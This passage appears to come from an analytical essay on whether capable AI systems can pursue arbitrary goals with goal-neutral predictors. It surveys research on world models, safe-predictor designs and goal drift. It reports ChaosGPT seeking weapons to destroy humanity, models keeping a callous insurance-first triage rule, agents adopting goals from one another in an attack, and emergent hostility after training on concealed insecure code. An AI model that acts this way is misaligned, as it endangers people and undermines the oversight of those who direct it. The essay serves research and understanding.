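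In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, which included mazes, the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm, lists of about 100 numbers were enough for navigation. The policies preserved long-range behaviour but blurred rewards that were close together. Touati and Ollivier accept that the method may not perform best on any particular reward, and that preparing for all rewards in a large environment may take very long lists and a lot of exploration. One of their remedies is to train the backward list only on features likely to matter, such as the player's position in Ms. Pac-Man. This saves space by using some information about the objective in advance, which makes the system less neutral.

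Researchers are still revising the method. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a "one-step" version that learns the two lists from recorded transitions and then derives a policy from the forward list. For the dispute about neutrality, existing results already show that a system can switch objectives without planning from scratch, though a system with short lists will serve some objectives much better than others.

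### Recovering a predictor from an agent

Distillation turns a composite into a single network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something close to the reverse. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, someone can work out the transition probabilities of its world just by giving it goals and observing its choices. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has a separate predictor inside it, or that it was built or trained in a particular way.

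The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the current state and doesn't choose at random.
- A goal is a sequence of up to `n` subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences.
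- For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least `1 − δ` times the best possible chance.

Let `P` be the true probability of some transition and `P̂` the estimate. Then, for any `n` above 1,

`|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )`

In the proof, an observer learns what a perfect agent predicts by offering it a series of bets. Suppose a paperclip machine works with probability 0.8 each time it runs. The agent meets its goal if it takes one opening action and the machine then succeeds at most `k` times in ten runs, or if it takes a different opening action and the machine succeeds more than `k` times. When `k` is 7, the second option has a probability of about 0.68, so the agent chooses it. When `k` is 8, the first has a probability of about 0.62, so the agent switches. The observer can infer from the switch at 8 out of 10 that the machine works about 80 per cent of the time.

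A less competent agent may switch at the wrong place, which makes the estimate less accurate. For the same machine, with goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.06 when `δ` is 0.1 and about 0.18 when `δ` is 0.9. Longer goals reduce the error even for a less competent agent. Rare events are harder to recover. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error for the agent with `δ` at 0.1 could be nearly five times that, so the agent might pass every test without knowing about an unlikely disaster.

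The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal, because the proof uses only a small set of them. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. But the result doesn't extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of that kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

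Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided `δ` is below one half. The proof needs that limit because an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin and still do at least half as well as possible, but its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the sequences get longer.

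Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in. In the proof, such an agent can move at random and will eventually reach the right places, so it only has to judge which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. It can also fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, since an agent that always sees the same thing could then succeed without knowing the probabilities.

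Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Still, the information is enough to build a composite. Someone could recover the probabilities from an agent that runs errands, then attach an objective that the agent never had. If the recovered probabilities were accurate enough, a planner could use them to find good policies for any well-defined objective in that world.

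The theorem applies directly only to an agent that accepts many goals, and a paperclip maximizer has one. But an observer could offer it paperclips for achieving other goals, as Yudkowsky's aliens offer money for paperclips. If the maximizer trusts the offer, its choices between bets should reveal what it knows. If it had saved memory by ignoring trees, it would do badly on bets about trees, and the model recovered from its choices would be poor on trees too. Value equivalence and the theorem are consistent here, since the range of goals an agent can handle determines how much of its world its model has to get right.

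### Whether the costs count against the thesis

The amount of data a learner needs to do well on one known reward, `SAH²/ε²`, is the same whether the reward is for paperclips, trees or human health. Within these worlds, a learner that can do well on any chosen reward is the kind of agent the weak form of the thesis requires. The extra factor of `S` is the additional data needed to keep one predictor ready for all rewards. The formula also gives some support to the strong form, because it doesn't increase for strange goals. This support is limited because the formula describes the hardest cases, so some rewards may need much less data than others. The formula also assumes that the learner can read off the reward for each state without effort, which is reasonable for counting paperclips but not for measuring happiness.

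Someone could object that an agent with a specialised predictor that needs few resources isn't highly intelligent. A chess program can't do anything except play chess, and the thesis is supposed to cover minds that can cope with new problems. On this view, the relevant agents are those whose predictors need many resources. Richens and colleagues give the objection some support, since their theorem implies that training an agent to handle a wide range of goals is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They argue that no training method can avoid this difficulty.

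This makes general intelligence harder to build but doesn't tie it to particular goals. An agent with an accurate model of its whole world can use it to make paperclips as easily as to improve health, and learning the model takes the same resources in either case. To turn this difficulty into an argument against the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that some goals make the model harder to learn even for an agent that tries to learn all of it. An agent that has to collect its own data might be an example if its goal stopped it from exploring, though a good maximizer would explore to achieve its goal.

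The costs are a bigger problem for forecasts based on the composite. Replacing a capable system's objective will produce a system that is capable at the new one only if its makers paid for knowledge that the old objective didn't need. A developer with one purpose and a small budget has little reason to pay for that, but a company that sells one model to millions of customers with different purposes has a strong reason, because it can spread the cost across them.

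## Whether trained predictors stay neutral when given a goal

The composite serves every goal equally well because its predictor is assumed to be goal-neutral. Training could give real predictors dispositions that help some goals and hinder others. Bengio and colleagues think developers could train a predictor without giving it any goals of its own, by changing what it learns from and what training rewards. Nobody has yet built their full design, so experiments so far have used ordinary language models.

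### Recording who said what

If most of the text on a subject repeats a falsehood, a language model will tend to repeat it too. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite every source before training begins. An advertisement that reads "This pill cures headaches" becomes something like "In 2019 the pill's maker claimed that it cures headaches". They call the maker's claim a communication act, and the record of it is true even if the pill is useless. They reserve the plain form, "The pill cures headaches", for measurements, proofs, the results of running programs, and hypotheses whose probability the predictor must estimate.

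A component called the Explainer generates statements that might explain each record. When a record contains someone's claim, these must include the statement that the claim is true. Suppose a pill's maker says it works, but the data also contain a careful trial in which it had no effect. The best explanation of all the data is probably that the pill doesn't work and its maker wants to sell it. The predictor can then give the pill a low chance of working and still correctly predict that the maker will keep praising it.

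This would help a wrapper that might otherwise get a condemnation when it queries the predictor about using the townspeople as raw material. With this predictor, the wrapper could use the plain form to get a probability for each number of paperclips, and a separate query to predict what people would say about the factory.

Nobody knows whether a trained predictor would keep statements of fact separate from reports of what people said. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data are things people said, so the predictor would see few plain statements of fact. Bengio and colleagues still expect it to favor factual explanations, because one fact can account for many claims from different sources. They suggest testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, but report no results. They also say that the predictor, like a human scientist, is not guaranteed to find the moral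 truth, if there is one.

### Keeping consequences out of training

The design also keeps the effects of the predictor's answers out of its training, a restriction Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. This rules out some fairly ordinary practices, such as saving several versions during training and keeping the one whose forecasts did best after release. Later events can, however, go into a larger dataset for a new training run. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't select for good or bad effects.

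This doesn't settle which forecast to publish when several would each become accurate if published, as in the earlier bank example. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the outside program, which must use explicit criteria that people can check, such as preferring the forecast that makes serious harm less likely. The value judgement is then written in readable code, as the composite's objective is.

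They also state the restriction mathematically, as a symmetry between futures that are equally likely before anyone uses the predictor. In a simplified version of their example, a counter moves one step left or right along a number line, and any published probability of a move to the right becomes the actual probability if it is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could steer the counter towards 10 by publishing a probability of 0.7 when the counter is below 10 and 0.3 when it is above.

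Left and right are otherwise alike, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them as mirror images. If it assigns probability 0.7 to a move right at position 5, it must assign 0.7 to a move left at −5. The predictor that steers towards 10 violates this symmetry, because it assigns only 0.3 to a move left at −5. But a predictor that steers towards 0 satisfies it, because 0 is its own mirror image, so the symmetry excludes only some hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues apply the symmetry to the training process, because an untrained predictor will almost certainly violate it, and they accept that it is hard to check from outside.

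### A limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor

Training involves chance, so it might produce a dangerous predictor even if nothing rewards danger. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely this is. To judge whether a predictor is dangerous, people choose a harmful event, such as a system escaping human control, and compare two policies. Under the first, an outside program releases the predictor's answers except those the predictor expects to be too harmful. Under the second, the program releases none. The predictor counts as dangerous if the first policy raises the log-odds of the event by more than a chosen threshold compared with the second.

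Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a threshold of log 2 means that a dangerous predictor more than doubles the odds of the event. If the event would otherwise have a probability of 1 in 1,000, a dangerous predictor raises that probability above about 2 in 1,000.

The proof sorts predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from those that ideal reasoning would draw from the same data and prior. The result is

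`probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell`

Before training, when the predictors' settings are random, some fraction of the predictors in each band is dangerous. `R_shell` is the largest of these fractions. `C_bad` limits how much training can multiply the fraction in any band. If `C_bad` is 50, a trained predictor in any band is at most 50 times as likely to be dangerous as an untrained one in the same band.

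With invented numbers, suppose there are only two bands. Before training, 1 predictor in 10 million is dangerous in the low-loss band and 1 in a million in the high-loss band, so `R_shell` is one in a million. Let `C_bad` be 50, and suppose training ends in the low-loss band with probability 0.7. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most

`0.7 × 50 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.3 × 50 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0000185`

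or about 1 in 54,000. The general limit, 50 × 10⁻⁶, is 1 in 20,000. It is looser, but it holds whichever band training ends in. If `C_bad` were a million, the limit would be 1, and the theorem would tell us nothing.

The argument therefore depends on two quantities, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. They argue that `R_shell` is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for safety. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1 predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 mistakes.

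Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The mistakes would probably be far from independent. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery never hurts anyone could approve all 10,000 replies because of that one error, so the true fraction might be vastly larger.

The argument for a small `C_bad` is that training doesn't reward harm, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them indirectly if some trait that improves predictions also tends to make a predictor dangerous. The theorem assumes any such effect is limited. Researchers could undermine a claim that `R_shell` is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

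The theorem also leaves several things out:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- people who use an honest predictor to do harm
- a prior or dataset that someone has rigged so that even ideal reasoning from it leads to harm
- several predictors that affect one another
- agents that people build on top of the predictor

Even an ideal predictor needs a further assumption, because many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to something harmful. Choosing the harmful event is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

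The composite is an agent built on top of a predictor, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A predictor can also be harmless without being goal-neutral. For example, it might forecast factories much better than forests, which would make it more useful for making paperclips than for planting trees.

### Goal agnosticism

The goal agnosticism *FAQ*, a forum post, is more optimistic about ordinary language models. It sets two conditions for calling a system goal agnostic. First, the system can't be described as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences it has whatever input it gets. Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of coming from a dangerously capable agent that resists correction.

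The post illustrates the conditions with a machine that has a two-position switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to cause the worst outcomes it can. It has no unconditional preferences, because its behaviour depends on the switch. But someone who set the switch at random would get the malicious behaviour half the time, so the machine fails the other condition. The post compares a large language model to a machine whose switch has 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which is malicious.

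Goal agnosticism differs from goal-neutrality. The post denies that goal agnosticism means being an optimizer whose goal people can swap at will. A system with no goals about the world could still give better forecasts for one objective than for another.

The post argues that goal agnosticism is likely because a good predictor has to keep different aims apart. Suppose a model learns to predict games of chess and of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If the aims of antichess affect its predictions of an ordinary game, it predicts a bad move, and training corrects the error. Training therefore ties each aim to the games where it belongs. The more players, authors and computer programs the training data include, the fewer aims they all share, and so the fewer the model could hold unconditionally.

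This argument is persuasive about antichess but less so about aims that nearly every author has. Most people want to stay alive, so a model of human writing would seldom predict badly by assuming that the author does. The post proposes adding program outputs, experimental records and other data with no human author. Training on these might teach the model to associate the wish to survive with human authors, though it would probably still give that wish to any human character it played.

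The post adds that trying to make later text easier to predict would immediately make a predictor less accurate. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and one of them usually leads to simpler text. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of about 0.69. If it gives the word that leads to simpler text 0.9 and the other 0.1, its expected loss rises to about 1.20. The later text doesn't become any easier to predict, because the training text is already written. Training that rewarded total correct predictions over an episode could remove this protection if the model's early predictions affected what came later.

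All this applies to base models, which have learned only to predict their training data. Companies usually train them further to be assistants that follow instructions and maintain a helpful character. The post suggests that this training builds the character's values into the model, so that they no longer depend on the prompt. It also suggests that the change was probably slight in the assistants of 2023, but gives no measurements.

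The *FAQ*'s author says in the comments that an agent built on a goal agnostic foundation is "almost certainly" not goal agnostic. One commenter proposes a search program in which the user supplies the rule for evaluating outcomes, which is close to the composite. The author replies that a version of this program could qualify as goal agnostic, but that a bad rule could have bad results. The author puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 30 per cent and attributes at least three-quarters of that risk to misuse.

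### Keeping to an assigned goal

Anyone can write any goal into a language model's instructions. In 2023 someone told an agent program called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it searched the web for powerful weapons and posted about its plans on Twitter. The episode illustrates how easy it is to give a model a terrible goal, but it doesn't measure how well a model can pursue one.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how reliably language models keep to a goal. Each model managed investments for a fictional company in a simulated stock market, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The simulation made the two goals conflict. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, such as an environmental group's message about polluted water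 or a pension fund's complaint about poor returns. None of these included an instruction to change its goal.

The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. A model that normally puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks, but only 60 per cent under pressure, has a drift score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four assistants (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), with 20 runs in each condition.

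| Assigned goal | Drift with a simple instruction |
|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimize emissions | 0.25 to 0.37 |

All four models drifted further from profit than from low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. The models may have cared more about the environment, but the pressure also differed between the two conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the articles and emails, and those for the environment may have been more persuasive. Arike and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

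While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked better if they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train assistants to have. An email saying that the model could help pensioners was more effective than a blunt demand. This suggests that assistant training leaves a disposition that competes with the assigned goal, although the researchers report the effect only as an observation and give no figures.

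A stronger instruction reduced drift significantly for every model and both goals. It told the model that profit, or low emissions, was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore everything else. So part of the original drift may have come from uncertainty about what the original instruction meant. Someone who hires a fund manager to make money usually expects her to care about other things too.

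In another test, the model was instructed to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later, and then to switch to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable stocks after the switch, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In general, models that had pursued profit for longer gave it up less completely.

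Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of earlier quarters. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the record with a single word fragment repeated to the same length, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of random replies. The models seem to have been continuing the pattern of their past behaviour. Text predictors naturally do this, but the composite doesn't, because its wrapper calculates every score afresh. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

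Newer models drifted much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-market test with assistants that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all now superseded. It assigned the goal of profit, used a very explicit instruction and ran each experiment ten times. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 quarters.

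They then gave the newer models a record of 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the investments for ten more. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini generally continued the drift. Versions that reasoned at length before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some of the others identified the goal but didn't pursue it effectively. A similar weakness may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI listed agents adopting goals from one another as a cause.

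Menon and colleagues also tried something close to swapping the composite's objective. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote its original instruction to make minimizing emissions its goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Claude that reasoned first usually succeeded. For some of these models, the record of past actions seems to have outweighed the new instruction.

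A different simulation gave the models a goal that many people would find objectionable, which was to order the queue in a hospital emergency room so that insured patients came before uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Patients in critical condition had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the model to put the sickest first. Over 45 steps, most of the newer models still kept fairly closely to the insurance rule, except for standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence is modest because each experiment had five runs, but it suggests that assistant training doesn't stop models from pursuing a callous goal when someone assigns it.

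### Preferences that nobody assigned

A model that follows its instructions could also have preferences of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. According to a critique by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), *Incoherent Values?*, Mazeika's team concluded that the models' choices fit a utility function and become more coherent as models get larger and more capable. If Mazeika's team is right, a large assistant might bring something like its own objective to every task.

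Ajayi and colleagues object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test, because a real preference should extend to new cases. Someone who would rather save a small wood than receive a prize should normally also choose saving a large forest over the same prize. To test this, they took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They call an outcome and its six variants a ladder, and they kept 100 ladders after checking them.

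The models chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, with 20 trials per pair. This gives each model 3,000 series of seven win rates. A series passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome gets stronger. The table shows the percentage of series that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
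| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning helped models of every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. Even with reasoning, about 1,240 of its 3,000 series contained at least one fall. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these preferences are, and that coherence doesn't simply grow with capability.

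The test is strict because a single drop in win rate from 0.50 to 0.45, a difference of one choice in 20, makes a whole series fail. It is also lenient, since a series passes if its win rate never changes. Still, the results are far from random. Seven different win rates in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times. The models seem to have real tendencies to choose some outcomes over others, but these are too irregular to describe as one settled objective.

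The test also has a built-in standard of better and worse. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked their order. An agent that consistently preferred smaller forests to larger ones would fail on that ladder, even though its preferences would be coherent. The measure works for assistants with fairly ordinary values, but it couldn't identify the strange, consistent agents that the orthogonality thesis allows.

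Even stable preferences wouldn't necessarily make a model's forecasts less neutral. A person who loves forests can accurately estimate how much timber a logging company will cut. The preferences would matter to the composite only if they affected the answers its wrapper uses, and the model's choices between outcomes don't show whether they do.

### When narrow training spreads

Developers can also give a model a goal by training it further. Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that this can change behaviour unrelated to the new task. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

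Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. So learning to write bad code isn't the whole explanation. The model also seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide flaws from a user, and to have applied it elsewhere. This fits the suspicion in the *FAQ* that further training can turn a character that a prompt used to call up into one that is always present.

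Training a model to pursue a new objective changes the network that makes its predictions, whereas replacing the composite's objective does not. Training may therefore also change how the model handles matters outside that objective. Some of this depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues, for example, traced much of the damage in models with planted behaviours to how they were trained. GPT-4o was already an assistant before Betley and colleagues trained it, so their result may partly reflect the character it got from earlier training. The result doesn't show that a base model's forecasts would become hostile, or even less accurate.

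### Testing opposed objectives

A direct test of neutrality would give one model pairs of opposed objectives that are equally hard to achieve, and compare how well it does at each. The test could use a simulated hospital whose rules make it as easy to lengthen patients' stays as to shorten them. Researchers could check this with an ordinary planning program that has access to the rules. Suppose this program achieves 90 per cent of the best possible score on both objectives, while a language model achieves 80 per cent when told to shorten stays and 50 per cent when told to lengthen them. The 30-point gap would then need an explanation other than the difficulty of the objectives.

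The model might have refused, planned badly or made worse forecasts, and only worse forecasts would show that its predictions aren't goal-neutral. Researchers could separate these possibilities in several steps:

1. They ask the model to forecast the results of each action, without mentioning an objective.
2. They assign one objective, ask for the same forecasts again, and let the model act.
3. They do the same with the opposite objective in a fresh conversation.
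4. They repeat the whole test with made-up words in place of "patient", "hospital" and "stay".
5. They attach a simple wrapper to the forecasts from the first step and have it choose actions for each objective.

If the forecasts change with the assigned objective, the model's predictions aren't neutral. If the forecasts stay the same but the model acts less effectively for one objective, the wrapper should do equally well at both, and the bias affects only how the model acts as an agent. If replacing the original words with made-up ones removes the gap, the model was probably reacting to what the original words meant. Unchanging forecasts could still favour one objective if they were more accurate about the actions that matter to it, so researchers would also have to compare the forecasts with what happens in the simulation.

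Detecting a small gap would take many runs. With 400 runs for each objective and a success rate near one half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 7 percentage points. Researchers would also need many different pairs of objectives, since a model might be neutral about hospital stays but not about weapons.

Arike and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing neutrality of the experiments on drift, because it assigned the same models two conflicting goals. But it measured how far the models strayed under pressure, used different messages for each goal, and didn't check that the goals were equally difficult. Menon and colleagues reversed the goal only from profit to emissions. In the emergency room, they focused on putting insured patients first, and a model that follows that rule might follow the opposite rule even better.

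Testing both a base model and the assistant made from it would help show where any bias comes from. A base model may not follow instructions reliably, so researchers could present the task as an unfinished document, such as a planner's report with a blank for each forecast. If both models favoured the same objectives, the bias would probably come from the pretraining text or from how the model learned to predict it. If only the assistant favoured them, its later training would be the more likely cause.
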